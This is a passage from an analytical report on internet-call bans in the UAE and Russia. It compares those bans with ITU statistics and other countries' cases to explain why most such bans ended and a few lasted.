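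Two companies, Etisalat (now part of e&) and du, held licences, and the regulator did not intend to issue any more that would cover internet calls. Either company could block an unlicensed service on its network unless the regulator told it not to. The policy exempted closed networks, so an employer could carry internet calls among its staff as long as nobody could use the network to talk to someone on a public one.

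The regulator said the policy protected competition. It accepted that internet calls might help consumers in the short term, but argued that allowing unregulated calls too early could delay "sustainable and meaningful competition". This made some sense in 2009, because du had entered the market only a few years before and a new phone company needs income from calls to pay for its network. But the argument should have weakened as du grew, and the same policy kept any third company from selling internet calls. In early 2026 the UAE government's *Telecommunications* page still listed Etisalat and du as the two companies licensed to provide landline, mobile and internet service.

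Officials also expected the policy to make money. In March 2010 Mohammed Gheyath, a director at the regulator, said it would "allow both operators to increase their revenue", according to Emirates 24/7's *Three operators cleared for VoIP*. The third operator in the headline was Yahsat, a satellite company.

Du's chief executive promised that it would soon offer internet calling, but du and Etisalat seem not to have hurried. TelecomTalk's *VoIP is prohibited in UAE, clarifies UAE’s regulatory authority* reported that neither had asked to offer the service when users were complaining that Skype calls failed. Like India's phone companies, the two operators had little reason to undercut their own international calls.

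### Stopping calls but not messages

The 2009 policy allowed operators to block unlicensed calls, and by 2017 they were required to. TDRA's *Internet Access Management* (2017) requires every licensed internet provider to block prohibited content, which it defines broadly enough to include apps and protocols. Unlicensed calling apps are prohibited as "illegal communication services", according to a statement by the regulator in Khaleej Times.

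The providers install the filters and pay for them. A filter can identify prohibited traffic by its web address, its pattern or its "digital footprint", and should affect lawful traffic as little as possible. When a provider cannot block prohibited traffic without also blocking lawful traffic, it has to ask the regulator, which weighs the importance of the lawful content against that of the prohibited content. The providers report regularly to the regulator and supply its offices with unfiltered connections so that it can check the filtering.

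WhatsApp calls are difficult to block without also blocking messages, because both come from the same app and are encrypted. But deep packet inspection can tell them apart by the size and timing of their packets, much as Bonfiglio and colleagues identified Skype calls. The regulator has not explained how the Emirati filters distinguish them.

Letting messages through probably makes the ban easier to live with, since people who lose only calls have less reason to protest than people who lose the whole app. It also keeps WhatsApp on people's phones, with a call button that might work as soon as they connect to a VPN. Analysys Mason's *COVID-19* reports an August and September 2019 survey of 4,500 smartphone users in the UAE and elsewhere, in which 70 per cent of the Emirati respondents used WhatsApp.

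The filters need maintenance. On 22 June 2017, WhatsApp calls began to work across the country. The National's *UAE residents welcome unblocked WhatsApp voice calls* reported that an update to the app appeared to have overridden the block, and that the regulator knew of no change that would allow the calls. The calls stopped working again within hours, according to The Express Tribune's *WhatsApp video, voice call features blocked in UAE again* (2017). If the update was the cause, it probably changed a feature that the filters relied on, and the operators adjusted them in less than a day.

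Residents can find it hard to tell who is responsible for the ban. According to Khaleej Times, the regulator has maintained that operators choose whether to make internet calls available. But the regulator's own policy requires them to block unlicensed apps. Someone who wants an app unblocked has to ask an operator, because the regulator accepts such requests only from operators. If the operator cannot resolve the request, it passes it to the regulator, which can refuse at its sole discretion.

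### Paying for an approved app

In 2017 the regulator approved two calling apps, BOTIM and C'Me, which Etisalat and du offered to their customers. The monthly fee was 50 dirhams ($13.60) for mobile users and 100 dirhams for Wi-Fi at home, according to Cherrayil's *No issue with licensed VoIP services in UAE*. BOTIM's developer was registered in the United States, Oxford Business Group noted, so approval was open to foreign companies. But they needed an operator's cooperation, and Analysys Mason reported that the apps worked only on the operator's own mobile or Wi-Fi network.

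These plans let the operators earn money from app-to-app calls, which normally incur no termination fees. Customers in the UAE paid the operator for permission to make these calls, on top of paying for their internet connection.

Most residents of the UAE are foreigners, and many are low-paid workers with families abroad. On one occasion when WhatsApp calls briefly worked, a watchman named Mohammed Hafsal told Khaleej Times that he spent half his salary on calling his family. Suppose he earned 1,000 dirhams a month and spent 500 on calls. The 50-dirham mobile plan would have cut that bill by 90 per cent, if his family had a smartphone and installed the same app. But it would still have taken 5 per cent of his salary for something that WhatsApp offers free in most countries.

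It is unclear how much the operators earn from the plans. In 2018, Oxford Business Group could find no figures for how many people used the apps, although du had been offering new subscribers several weeks free. Every 100,000 customers on the mobile plan would bring in 60 million dirhams ($16 million) a year, before any payment to the app's developer.

The operators may gain more from the ordinary international calls that the ban preserves. Analysys Mason (2018) wrote that mobile operators in the Middle East blocked calling apps to limit the loss of revenue from such calls. In 2020 the firm expected Emirati operators' income from international calls to fall faster if the regulator allowed more apps.

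The best-known foreign companies did not reach a deal. In 2018 Majed Al Mesmar, the regulator's deputy head, told Cherrayil that apart from BOTIM and C'Me "no other players have approached us". But Microsoft had told Cherrayil's newspaper that April that it was negotiating with the regulator to lift the ban on Skype, so Al Mesmar may have meant that nobody else had applied through an operator. Analysys Mason reported that the regulator held talks with both Microsoft and Apple that year, apparently without agreement.

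Gulf Business later reported on three more local apps, HiU, Yzer and Voico. Voico offered calls to countries including India, Pakistan and Egypt, but it was not yet available to du's customers, so access to even an approved app could depend on a person's operator.

### The risk of using a VPN

Bird & Bird's *UAE amends the law on use of VPNs* describes VPNs as widely used in the UAE to reach blocked calling apps. VPNs are legal in themselves, but under a 2016 amendment to the cybercrime law, anyone who disguises an internet address to commit or hide a crime faces imprisonment, a fine of 500,000 to 2 million dirhams ($136,000 to $545,000), or both. A new cybercrime law in 2021 kept the offence and the range of fines.

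The penalty therefore applies to a WhatsApp call over a VPN only if the call is a crime, and the law is not clear on that point. The 2009 policy required providers of internet calls to have a licence but set no penalty for people who make the calls. The law firm DLA Piper warns of fines and imprisonment for providing illegal telecommunications services, and says only that this may "possibly" include internet calls. The regulator went further in the statement quoted by Khaleej Times, warning that anyone who uses internet calls illegally "may be committing a criminal offence". Gulf News' *Is VoIP (internet call) legal in the UAE?* likewise tells readers that they may use a VPN provided they do not break the rules on internet calls.

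It is uncertain whether prosecutors have ever charged anyone merely for calling home in this way. The threat could work without many prosecutions, however, because the lawful alternative costs so little. Someone who makes free calls over a VPN instead of buying a 50-dirham plan saves 600 dirhams a year. If money is all that matters, this is worthwhile only while

p < s ÷ f

where p is the chance of a fine in a given year, s is the yearly saving and f is the fine. With the minimum fine of 500,000 dirhams, p has to be below 0.0012, or about one in 830. A caller who thinks the risk is higher than that should buy the plan, even before considering prison.

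Without approved apps, the same fine would deter fewer people. A watchman who spent 500 dirhams a month on ordinary calls would save 6,000 a year by using a VPN, so on average he would gain money if his chance of being fined that year was below about one in 83. In this example, the approved apps make the threat ten times as effective. Few people do this calculation, and a caller who has never heard of a prosecution may treat the risk as zero.

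Companies may have less to worry about. Sukhdev Singh of the research firm Kantar TNS told Cherrayil that big businesses used their own VPNs for Skype calls. The regulator had said in 2016 that companies and banks could use VPNs to reach their internal networks. It was not clear that this permission covered Skype, but a state that wants international companies to stay can hardly ban the encrypted connections they all use. The filtering policy partly reflects this, since it prohibits technologies designed and used "exclusively" to reach prohibited content, which does not describe an ordinary company VPN.

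### ToTok

In 2019 the regulator allowed ToTok, a locally developed app that offered free voice and video calls over mobile and fixed connections. It quickly became popular with residents. That December the New York Times reported that American officials, relying on a classified intelligence assessment, believed the Emirati government used ToTok to track users' conversations, movements and contacts. The company behind the app denied spying on its users.

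The officials did not publish the assessment, so outsiders could not check the claim. Apple and Google removed ToTok from their stores because of privacy issues, according to Analysys Mason. The two American companies had removed an app that the local regulator wanted people to have, whereas in China the government had used the app stores to get rid of a foreign app. Copies of ToTok already on people's phones still worked. Analysys Mason found in 2020 that ToTok was still popular in the UAE and that the regulator still permitted it. Khaleej Times later included it in a list of 17 approved apps.

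The UAE's tolerance of ToTok suggests that the ban isn't only meant to protect the operators' revenue. A free app competes with a 50-dirham plan, so a regulator that cared only about income would have had little reason to allow it. The regulator may also want calls to be open to interception. DLA Piper notes that the regulator has objected to calling services that did not allow lawful interception, which would include WhatsApp and FaceTime because of their encryption.

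Interception does not fully explain the pattern either. Microsoft could decrypt ordinary Skype calls, yet the consumer version of Skype was still not allowed in 2020. Revenue or licensing seems a better explanation. Requiring approval also gave the regulator some influence over an app's developer, which it could use for interception or for revenue and licensing, without having to decide which mattered more.

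### Pressure to lift the ban

The ban had prominent critics inside the country. Khalaf Al Habtoor, an Emirati businessman, argued publicly that a country that aims to be "number one" should not deny its residents a service available everywhere else. He addressed his appeal to the mobile operators, according to Gulf News. Saeed Al Remeithi, a member of the Federal National Council, the country's advisory parliament, had called restrictions on services such as Snapchat a source of "embarrassment", The National reported.

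Both men were worried about the country's reputation, but migrant workers had the most to lose, in money and in contact with their families. They were also badly placed to campaign, because the UAE tolerates little public protest and most foreign workers need a job to keep their visas. This probably helps to explain why there was no boycott like Morocco's, even though many residents were plainly unhappy with the ban.

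In late 2019 it seemed the critics might succeed. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, a senior cybersecurity official, said in an interview that the authorities now had a good understanding with WhatsApp and that its calls would be allowed "soon". A year later he said that WhatsApp had been open for a limited time as a test. He also said that some regulations still needed attention but, according to Khaleej Times, did not specify which.

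The regulator made a larger exception in March 2020, when the pandemic had closed offices and schools, by allowing Microsoft Teams, Skype for Business, Google Hangouts and Zoom. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the permission was "exceptional" and temporary, and that WhatsApp, FaceTime and ordinary Skype stayed blocked even though residents kept asking for them. Oman also distinguished between apps for work or study and apps for private calls.

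Analysys Mason thought the regulator might find it hard to reverse the change once people were used to the new apps, and advised operators to prepare for a gradual end to the ban. The first part of that forecast proved right. Teams and Zoom were still on the later Khaleej Times list after the emergency had ended, along with Slack and Cisco Webex. WhatsApp and FaceTime were not on the list.

The exceptions may have helped the ban survive by leaving fewer people with an urgent reason to oppose the remaining restrictions. The Saudi government had cited lower business costs as a reason for lifting its own ban, but companies in the UAE could now hold video meetings without any change to the rule on WhatsApp. Workers could also use Zoom to see their families, if someone at the other end knew how to join a meeting.

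Expo 2020, a world's fair delayed by a year, opened in Dubai in October 2021. Gulf News reported that people at the site found they could make WhatsApp calls the day before it opened. Morocco had lifted its whole ban before its climate conference, but the UAE could let visitors make calls without lifting its own. Under the 2017 filtering policy, an organisation can request an exemption for a particular internet line by giving a reason and identifying the people who will use the line. Such an exemption may explain the calls at the Expo site.

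Calls on blocked apps have also started working without any announcement. Gulf News reported that FaceTime calls once got through for some users, though a few were cut off after several seconds, while WhatsApp and Skype calls still failed. Neither Apple nor the regulator immediately explained the change. Such episodes could be tests, faults or quiet concessions, and residents can't reliably tell which.

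### Who still gets round it

Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, might have weakened the operators' control by offering a new way to connect to the internet. It began selling to Emirati households in 2026, at first for 230 dirhams a month. Hilotin reported in *Starlink 'sells like hotcakes' in the UAE* that the regulator gave it a ten-year licence on 28 August. The licence put Starlink under the same oversight as Etisalat and du (The National, 2026). It covers broadband and does not in itself allow Starlink to sell ordinary mobile service.

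The technology site tbreak tells buyers not to expect WhatsApp calls to work over Starlink, and treats the restrictions on internet calls as still in force in 2026. It bases this advice on the regulations and online forum discussions, and reports no test. It adds that the usual filters can be applied if Starlink routes its traffic through ground equipment in the UAE. As long as Starlink needs a licence to sell there, the regulator can give the company orders, wherever its satellites are.

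Nobody seems to have counted how many residents make calls on blocked apps. Analysys Mason's figure of 70 per cent includes people who used WhatsApp only for messages, so it does not measure calling. The firm reported that some consumers and businesses used VPNs to avoid the restrictions, but did not say how many.

The best evidence is indirect, but the filters evidently kept many people from making calls they wanted to make. When WhatsApp calls worked for a few hours in June 2017, an Arabic hashtag about them trended for hours. If most people had already been calling through VPNs, they would hardly have noticed. ToTok's popularity also supports this conclusion, and Analysys Mason took it as a sign of large unmet demand for calls. Both episodes came before the exceptions of 2020, which gave residents more lawful ways to call and less reason to risk unlawful ones.

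The ban has probably steered most internet calls towards approved services, although anyone willing to use a VPN can still avoid it. That is good enough for the operators, who lose only one customer's payments for each person who evades the ban. The ban is less useful for surveillance, because the people the police most want to listen to have the strongest reason to use a VPN.

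## Russia since 2025: restricting calls in WhatsApp and Telegram

In August 2025 Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began to interfere with calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, which Russians had been making for free for years. At first it stopped calls and left messages alone, as the UAE's filters do. By the following spring neither app worked properly in Russia without a VPN. Each had about 90 million users or more in a country of 143 million, so restricting them was a far larger undertaking than the bans in Morocco or the UAE.

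### From calls to whole apps

The idea may have come from the phone companies. According to The Insider's *Russian authorities disrupt WhatsApp and Telegram service*, a source at one operator told the news outlet RBC that the operators had proposed in May 2025 to block calls in foreign messaging apps. The four big mobile operators did not confirm this. According to www1.ru's *Calls via Telegram and WhatsApp are proposed to be banned in Russia* (2025), the operators argued that sanctions had made equipment more expensive, customers were using much more data, and the competition authority had refused a large price rise. Moving calls back to the phone network would bring in money and, they said, reduce crime.

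In October 2024 Andrey Lipov, the head of the regulator Roskomnadzor, described a "tough option" against fraud, under which nobody could make calls through an app until its owner complied with the regulator's demands. Mediazona's *Russia blocks WhatsApp, Telegram calls to “fight crime”* (2025) cited this threat when calls began to fail in August 2025. Calls still connected, but the sound was too broken up for a conversation. The monitoring project NA Svyazi found complaints from at least 27 regions on 11 and 12 August.

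On 13 August Roskomnadzor confirmed that it was "partially" restricting calls in both apps. It called them the main voice services used for fraud, extortion and recruiting Russians for sabotage and terrorism. It added that it was introducing "no other restrictions on their functionality", according to TASS's *Russia partially restricts calls in Telegram and WhatsApp messengers*.

That assurance held for about ten weeks, until the regulator confirmed in late October that it was restricting the apps more generally. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian telecom operators block new users from registering with Telegram and WhatsApp* (2025) reported that calls were by then "virtually impossible" and that operators were said to be withholding the codes new users needed to sign up. The newspaper tested this by trying to change the phone number on two Telegram accounts, and succeeded with one.

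On 4 December Roskomnadzor announced that it had blocked FaceTime, Apple's calling service, again citing terrorism and fraud. It started to slow Telegram on 10 February 2026. Two days later the Kremlin confirmed that Russia had blocked WhatsApp and suggested that people switch to MAX, a state-backed messenger (The Express Tribune, *Kremlin confirms that Russia has blocked WhatsApp*, 2026).

The best measurements of the Telegram block come from OONI, an international project whose volunteers run software to test whether they can reach particular sites and apps. On 20 March, 72 per cent of its Russian tests of Telegram showed signs of blocking, rising to 95 per cent by 10 April, according to Meduza's *Telegram blocking rate in Russia reaches 95%* (2026). A bad connection can also make a test fail, but ordinary faults do not produce rates this high. In July the security service, the FSB, charged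 Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with aiding terrorism.

### Filters that the regulator runs itself

Since 2019 Russian law has required every internet provider to install filtering equipment, known by its Russian initials as TSPU, which the state supplies and controls. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) says that the equipment lets the authorities intercept and manipulate traffic. Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, can change the filtering rules inside many companies' networks without asking the companies to do it, and providers cannot change those rules to keep their customers happy. In the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, providers run their own filters and report to the regulator.

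Roskomnadzor had tried to block Telegram in 2018, after a court ruling based on a law that required internet companies to hand over encryption keys. Internet providers blocked a list of addresses, but Telegram kept moving to new ones, many of them rented from Amazon and Google. The regulator blocked millions of addresses and cut off unrelated services that shared them, but failed to stop Telegram. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in 2020. Equipment that examines packets can look for an app's traffic at any address, so a block no longer has to rely on a list of addresses.

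The filters were also evidently aimed at WhatsApp and Telegram rather than at internet calls in general. The Insider noted that another messenger, Imo, kept working in August 2025 although its calls used similar technology.

Slowing traffic works especially well against calls, which tolerate far less delay than text messages. It was also hard to prove, because mobile internet shutdowns were common across Russia that summer and users with a bad connection could not easily tell whether the cause was deliberate filtering or a technical fault.

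In February 2026 the authorities added another method. They removed at least 13 domains, including WhatsApp's and YouTube's, from Russia's national domain name system, which devices use to turn names into internet addresses. A phone that relied on this system would receive a response that WhatsApp's domain did not exist. A VPN gets around this as well as the filters, because it lets the phone look up the address abroad.

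### MAX

VK, a company whose owners have close ties to the government, created MAX in March 2025. It combines messages and calls with access to state services and digital documents. From September 2025 the government required sellers to preinstall it on every smartphone and tablet. Schools and universities had to move their communications to it, and officials threatened housing associations with heavy fines if they did not switch. Some people could not get into Gosuslugi, the state services website, without installing MAX.

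These measures solved a problem for the Russian state, which wanted to remove the apps that most people used. China had not faced this problem when Skype left its app stores, because most Chinese people already used WeChat or QQ. A Russian parent whose child's school posts notices on MAX has to install it, and once enough parents have installed it, they can call one another there too.

OSW's *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis from a research institute in Warsaw, reported that MAX had 107 million registered users by April but that people limited their use of it because of its surveillance features. Experts cited by Human Rights Watch said that the app repeatedly contacted WhatsApp's and Telegram's domains and may have been checking whether the phone was using a VPN. MAX denied this.

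Apple removed MAX from its store in June 2026, and Google removed VK's apps in July. The Russian state could not make the two American companies distribute MAX, although it could require shops to preinstall it.

### How many people got round the blocks

The authorities restricted VPNs at the same time. Roskomnadzor said in February 2026 that it had blocked 469 VPN services, and its filters had also targeted the three most popular VPN protocols since December 2025. In April, on the digital ministry's instructions, more than 20 Russian sites, including the largest bank, the main online shops and Gosuslugi, began blocking visitors who used a VPN. This makes evasion tiresome even when the filters miss it. An interior designer in Moscow told Osborn (2026), in *Two phones and an app*, that she turns on a VPN to chat with friends on WhatsApp, turns it off to buy a train ticket, and keeps a second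 phone for clients who write to her on MAX.

OSW estimated that at least 40 per cent of Russians used VPNs. Counts of the apps' users better show what the blocks achieved, though they come from different companies and measure different things. *WhatsApp минус 43%, Telegram минус 49%* (Antipov, 2026) reports the daily figures from the advertising group Rodnaya Rech; the January values were calculated from the published percentage changes. Kommersant's *Новый app развития* (2026) reports the monthly figures from the analytics firm Digital Budget, which cover only Android phones.

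| Users, in millions | WhatsApp | Telegram | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily, January 2026 | 44.9 | 79.3 | 50.2 |
| Daily, May 2026 | 25.6 | 40.2 | 68.6 |
| Monthly on Android, September 2025 | 82 | 91 | not given |
| Monthly on Android, September 2026 | 57.9 | 114 | not given |

WhatsApp lost both monthly and daily users, while Telegram's monthly and daily figures moved in opposite directions. Part of that difference could be real, since someone who turns on a VPN once a week to read a few channels counts as a monthly user but rarely as a daily one. But 114 million monthly users would be four fifths of the population, on Android phones alone, for an app that barely functioned without a workaround. The daily figures are easier to believe. In early April, Durov claimed that 65 million people used Telegram daily by VPN (Meduza, *Telegram founder says 65 million Russians use app daily via VPN*,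 2026). Telegram can count its accounts, but Durov had a strong reason to make the block look futile.

If the May figures are roughly right, 40 million people still reached Telegram every day and almost as many had stopped using it daily, so the block worked only partly. These figures don't include calls, which need a faster and steadier VPN connection than messages do, so calling probably fell further.

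WhatsApp's monthly audience grew slightly in July and August 2026, its first growth in a year. Kommersant's experts disagreed about the cause. One thought that people had finally set up workarounds, another pointed to the removal of MAX from the app stores, and a third thought that everyone willing to leave had left. Such claims have become harder to check. In early October, Kommersant found that the audience-measurement company Mediascope no longer showed its messenger figures on its website.

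### Fraud before and after

The government presented the restrictions as a response to telephone fraud, which is a serious problem in Russia. Roskomnadzor argued that its Antifraud system, which has blocked calls from faked numbers on the phone network since 2024, had driven nearly all such calls into foreign apps, and that the apps' owners had ignored its demands for action. The digital ministry said calls would return once the apps obeyed Russian law. Telegram replied that it removes millions of pieces of harmful content.

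Phone calls accounted for 45.6 per cent of fraud schemes and messaging apps for only about 15 per cent, according to central bank figures cited by the journalist Andrey Zakharov, whom Mediazona quoted. It is plausible that fraudsters move when one channel closes, but if they left the phone network for WhatsApp so readily, they could presumably leave WhatsApp for something else.

The Bank of Russia also publishes the number and value of frauds that customers report. The table combines figures from *Countering fraudulent transactions* (2025), *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025) and *Antifraud measures* (2026), and the average theft is calculated from those figures.

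| Quarter | Calls in the two apps | Frauds | Amount stolen | Average theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Working | 273,100 | 6.3bn roubles | 23,100 roubles |
| July–September 2025 | Restricted from August | 460,100 | 8.2bn roubles | 17,800 roubles |
| January–March 2026 | Almost impossible | 495,800 | 7.4bn roubles | 14,900 roubles |

Reported frauds rose by more than 80 per cent, but the bank attributed much of the initial rise to a new function in several large banks' apps that made thefts easier to report. The falling average loss fits that explanation, since people would now bother to report small losses. The increase therefore does not show that the restriction backfired.

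The amount stolen is a better guide. It too was higher in early 2026 than in the spring of 2025, but losses that spring were unusually low, 15.9 per cent below the average of the preceding four quarters. That average works out at about 7.5 billion roubles, almost exactly what fraudsters took in the first quarter of 2026 (roughly $90 million). So total losses were about the same as before the restriction. But the total includes malware attacks on companies, and a rise in other kinds of fraud could hide a fall in fraud by messenger. A proper test would compare the share of thefts that began with a call in an app before and after August 2025. There is not even a rough data series for terrorism and sabotage.

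The choice of targets also fits the official reason badly. In July 2026 Denis Kuskov, head of the analysis firm Telecom Daily, asked on the radio station Govorit Moskva why Chinese services that also kept no data in Russia still worked when WhatsApp and Telegram did not. He was asking for the rules to be applied to everyone, not opposing them.

### Revenue or control

The operators did get more calls. The ministry said that voice traffic on mobile networks rose by 20 to 30 per cent in August 2025, while the operator T2 reported average growth of about 9 per cent on its own network, according to www1.ru's *Voice traffic in Russian mobile networks increased by 20–30%* (2025). The Russian publisher Open Systems quoted MTS as saying that calls per customer from January to July 2026 were up by a third on a year earlier and that text messages had doubled. Mobile internet outages must account for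 some of the increase. The extra calls may not have brought in much more money, because customers who pay for a monthly bundle of minutes can use more of them at no extra charge.

The government seems to have restricted calls to move Russians onto MAX, an app that its security services can read, though revenue probably explains why the operators welcomed the restriction. Durov and Human Rights Watch both make this case, and the promotion of MAX supports it. So do the later blocks. Calls had largely stopped by October 2025, and a government protecting call revenue could have stopped there, but it went on to block messages, Telegram's news channels and the VPNs that people used to reach them. The Insider also doubted the revenue motive, arguing that operators who wanted their calls back would have wanted MAX blocked as well. This is weaker evidence, because the operators may have asked only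 for what the government was likely to grant.

The policy has also hurt the government in ways that a revenue motive would hardly justify. OSW reported that 85 per cent of companies surveyed by the main business association called the effects of the internet restrictions "critical" or "significant". Troops at the front lost a tool they relied on. Pro-government Telegram channels lost about 40 per cent of their views in the second half of March, while opposition channels, whose readers were more likely to have a VPN, lost 17 per cent. Approval of Putin's policies in the state pollster's surveys fell from 75.1 per cent in January to 67.8 per cent in early April, though the economy was also deteriorating.

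Discontent won some concessions. The authorities responded to unauthorised protests around the country by searching and arresting organisers, but they also postponed until the autumn a planned charge for foreign internet traffic that would have made VPNs expensive (InternetUA's *Росіяни почали протестувати проти кремля* (2026), summarising the analyst Mykhailo Komin). They did not unblock the apps. Morocco's government gave way under much milder pressure, but it had less at stake than the Kremlin believes it has.

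Central control made the Russian block possible at a scale where the 2018 attempt had failed, and the regulator did not have to supervise every provider. It also means that one mistaken rule can cut off customers of every provider at once. A rule meant to block VPNs, for example, can also block banks, which use encrypted connections too. In early April 2026, banking apps failed across Russia and many people had to pay in cash. TechSpot (2026) reported that Bloomberg's unnamed industry sources thought the new VPN filtering might be responsible.

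## Why most bans ended and a few lasted

Russia began restricting internet calls long after most countries had stopped. In 2004, 80 countries banned internet telephony and 46 explicitly allowed it. By mid-2009, 49 banned it and 92 allowed it, according to ITU figures in Biggs's paper.

### What the ITU counted

The ITU sorted countries into four legal categories: "banned", "allowed", "no framework" and "closed". In "no framework" countries, no specific rule covered internet telephony, and Biggs considered it tolerated. In "closed" countries, either phone companies could use the technology but nobody could sell it to the public, or only the incumbent had a licence to offer it. The last column comes from a later count for the ITU in *Global ICT Regulatory Outlook 2018* (Maddens, Lozanova and colleagues, 2018).

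| Legal status | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned | 80 | 58 | 49 | 27 |
| Closed | 8 | 12 | 11 | 22 |
| No framework | 57 | 42 | 39 | 33 |
| Allowed | 46 | 79 | 92 | 108 |

Between 2004 and 2009 the number of bans fell from 35 to 24 in sub-Saharan Africa, from 16 to 9 in the Asia-Pacific region, from 15 to 9 in the Arab states and from 8 to 6 in the Americas. Europe and the former Soviet states had five bans in 2004 and one in 2008. Almost half the bans left in 2009 were in sub-Saharan Africa.

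The doubling of the "allowed" group overstates the change. The group gained 46 countries, but the number of bans fell by only 31. Most of the difference must come from countries that had tolerated internet calls and then wrote a rule permitting them.

After 2009 some countries may have replaced a ban with a monopoly. By 2017 the number of bans had fallen by another 22, but the "closed" group had doubled, so the two groups together shrank only from 60 countries to 49.

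Maddens and colleagues also report that the share of countries where individuals may use internet telephony rose from 41 to 82 per cent between 2007 and 2017. The two figures probably measure different things. The 41 per cent matches the 79 countries that explicitly allowed it in 2007, but only 57 per cent of countries explicitly allowed it in 2017. Adding the countries that tolerated it in each year gives a smaller rise, from 63 to 74 per cent. The report's text also gives 34 bans in 2017 instead of 27, perhaps because the higher figure includes every country where individuals could not use internet telephony.

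There seems to be no later count in the four categories. The ITU still collects data on whether individuals may use internet telephony, but this is one of 50 indicators that make up a country's score in *ICT Regulatory Tracker 2007-2024* (Philbeck, 2026), so the score alone does not show whether a country has a ban.

The categories describe the law, but practice often differed. Saudi Arabia was in the tolerant group in 2009 but blocked Viber in 2013. Mauritania issued licences for internet telephony in 2006, but by 2009 no operator had begun to sell it. The VON Coalition complained that incumbents blocked internet calls on their own initiative where the law was unclear.

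Legal permission did not always prevent blocking either. The ITU's 2014 study *Implementation of IP telecommunication services in developing countries* lists South Korea among its success stories. Yet after a complaint in 2012, the country's regulator agreed that mobile operators could block calling apps or charge the companies behind them. Cullen International's *Latest global trends in regulating communications apps* (2024) found no other regulator that had agreed to this, so its comparison evidently did not include the UAE.

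The word "ban" covers different rules. Verizon attached a 2015 ITU table to its letter to India's regulator. In the table, Ethiopia reported that people could use internet telephony privately but could not sell it, and the Comoros gave a similar answer. Some answers were old, such as Eritrea's, which dated from 2005.

### The cases compared

| Case | Target | Control point | Main evasion | Duration | What ended or sustained it |
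|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, 2002 | All internet calls | Internet providers' routers | New ports and relay servers | 26 days at most | Court order, then the end of the monopoly |
| Madison River, US | Vonage | One provider's routers | New ports | Ended by March 2005 | Regulator's inquiry |
| Telefónica, Chile | Rival internet calls | Wholesale contracts | None documented | About six years | Competition tribunal |
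| China, 2017 | Skype | App stores | Installed copies and direct downloads | From 2017; Skype closed in 2025 | Popular domestic apps |
| India | Internet calls to and from Indian phones | Licences and links to the phone network | Grey-market termination | From 2002, relaxed in 2006 and 2018 | Cheap domestic calls; the fee on foreign calls remains |
| Bangladesh | Unlicensed delivery of foreign calls | Gateways and SIM cards | SIM boxes | Since 2004 or earlier | Revenue from incoming calls |
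| Morocco | Calls in apps | Three mobile operators | VPNs and Wi-Fi | About ten months, with a pause | Climate conference and probably public anger |
| Saudi Arabia | Calls in apps | Phone companies | Probably VPNs | 2013 to 2017; some apps stayed blocked | Economic reform |
| UAE | All unlicensed internet calls | Two operators' filters | VPNs | Since at least 2006 | Approved apps and legal threats |
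| Russia | Calls in WhatsApp and Telegram, later the whole apps | Filters run by the state | VPNs | Since August 2025 | Central control and a state-backed app |

### Evasion

People in Morocco, the UAE and Russia used VPNs to get round the blocks. Morocco's ban ended within a year, while the UAE's has lasted about two decades, so the existence of a workaround cannot explain why a ban ends. Evasion would cause a ban to end only if it became so common that the ban stopped working and the government lifted it for that reason.

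Russia's regulator tried to block Telegram in 2018, failed, and gave up after two years. In 2025 it returned with filters that worked much better.

More often, a government kept a ban that many people were breaking. The consultancy Budde Research estimated in 2007 that unlicensed companies carried at least 10 per cent of international calls in virtually every African country. Biggs reports that the authorities raided premises, seized equipment and filtered traffic, and that some countries could jail people for making internet calls. This grey market survived, though it was smaller where penalties were harsher. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa still had a ban in 2009.

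Evasion was also common where internet calls were legal, because many phone companies had not passed on their savings to customers. Repealing a ban therefore did not necessarily end the grey market. In Bangladesh the government licensed internet calls but kept the fee on calls from abroad, and SIM boxes remained profitable.

Panama's 2002 block ended in court before evasion could have much effect. In Morocco, evasion grew quickly, but it is unclear how many callers managed it or whether the regulator, ANRT, cared. Evasion probably made some bans less worth defending, but it was rarely enough to get them repealed.

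### Monopolies with an end date

Some bans ended on a date set in advance. In its 1999 survey, which it warned might be incomplete, the ITU recorded that Estonia's ban on internet telephony would expire on 31 December 2000. Estonia later reported that it had no restrictions.

A monopoly could prevent a government from lifting a ban it wanted to lift. In June 2008 Cable & Wireless warned Antigua and Barbuda that ending its restriction on internet telephony before passing a new telecommunications law would violate the company's exclusive rights. The country still had the ban in 2009. It opened international calls to competition in 2012, and licensed companies could then use internet telephony to provide them.

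The worldwide figures roughly fit this explanation. Maddens and colleagues report that the share of countries with a monopoly on the international gateway, through which calls and data enter and leave, fell from 52 per cent in 2007 to 24 per cent in 2017. Over the same decade the number of bans fell by more than half. Half of the Arab states still had a monopoly gateway in 2017, compared with fewer than a tenth of European countries.

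A monopoly did not always lead to a ban. In 2007 about 99 countries had a monopoly gateway, but only 70 were in the "banned" or "closed" groups. At least 29 countries with a monopoly therefore allowed or tolerated internet telephony.

Trade commitments may have hastened the end of some monopolies. In 1997 members of the World Trade Organization finished negotiations on opening their telecommunications markets. Biggs quotes an assessment of the Caribbean nine years later, which found that nearly every country had new laws and an independent regulator, but that most people still paid high prices. None of the bans in the table ended because of a trade ruling, so these commitments had at most an indirect effect.

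### Incumbents and prices

By 2007 internet telephony carried an estimated 23 per cent of the world's international voice traffic, much of it for incumbent phone companies. Incumbents could use the technology to cut their own costs and still ask for a ban that kept it from their customers. In 2004 between a fifth and a quarter of African incumbents carried some international calls this way, while 35 of the region's 42 countries still had a ban. Sudan let licensed operators send international calls over the internet but did not authorise the service for consumers.

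Etisalat, an even clearer example, built a network for carrying voice, video and data as packets in 2006 and 2007. The UAE kept its ban even though Etisalat's chief executive said in January 2008 that he did not expect internet calls to have a huge net effect on the company, and that they could be "ultimately good for the economy".

After years of resisting internet telephony in the Caribbean, Cable & Wireless launched its own service, Netspeak. By then it faced well-funded competitors and the growth of mobile phones, and Biggs attributes the change in the region to these two factors. Netspeak was therefore probably a result of the more open market rather than the reason for it.

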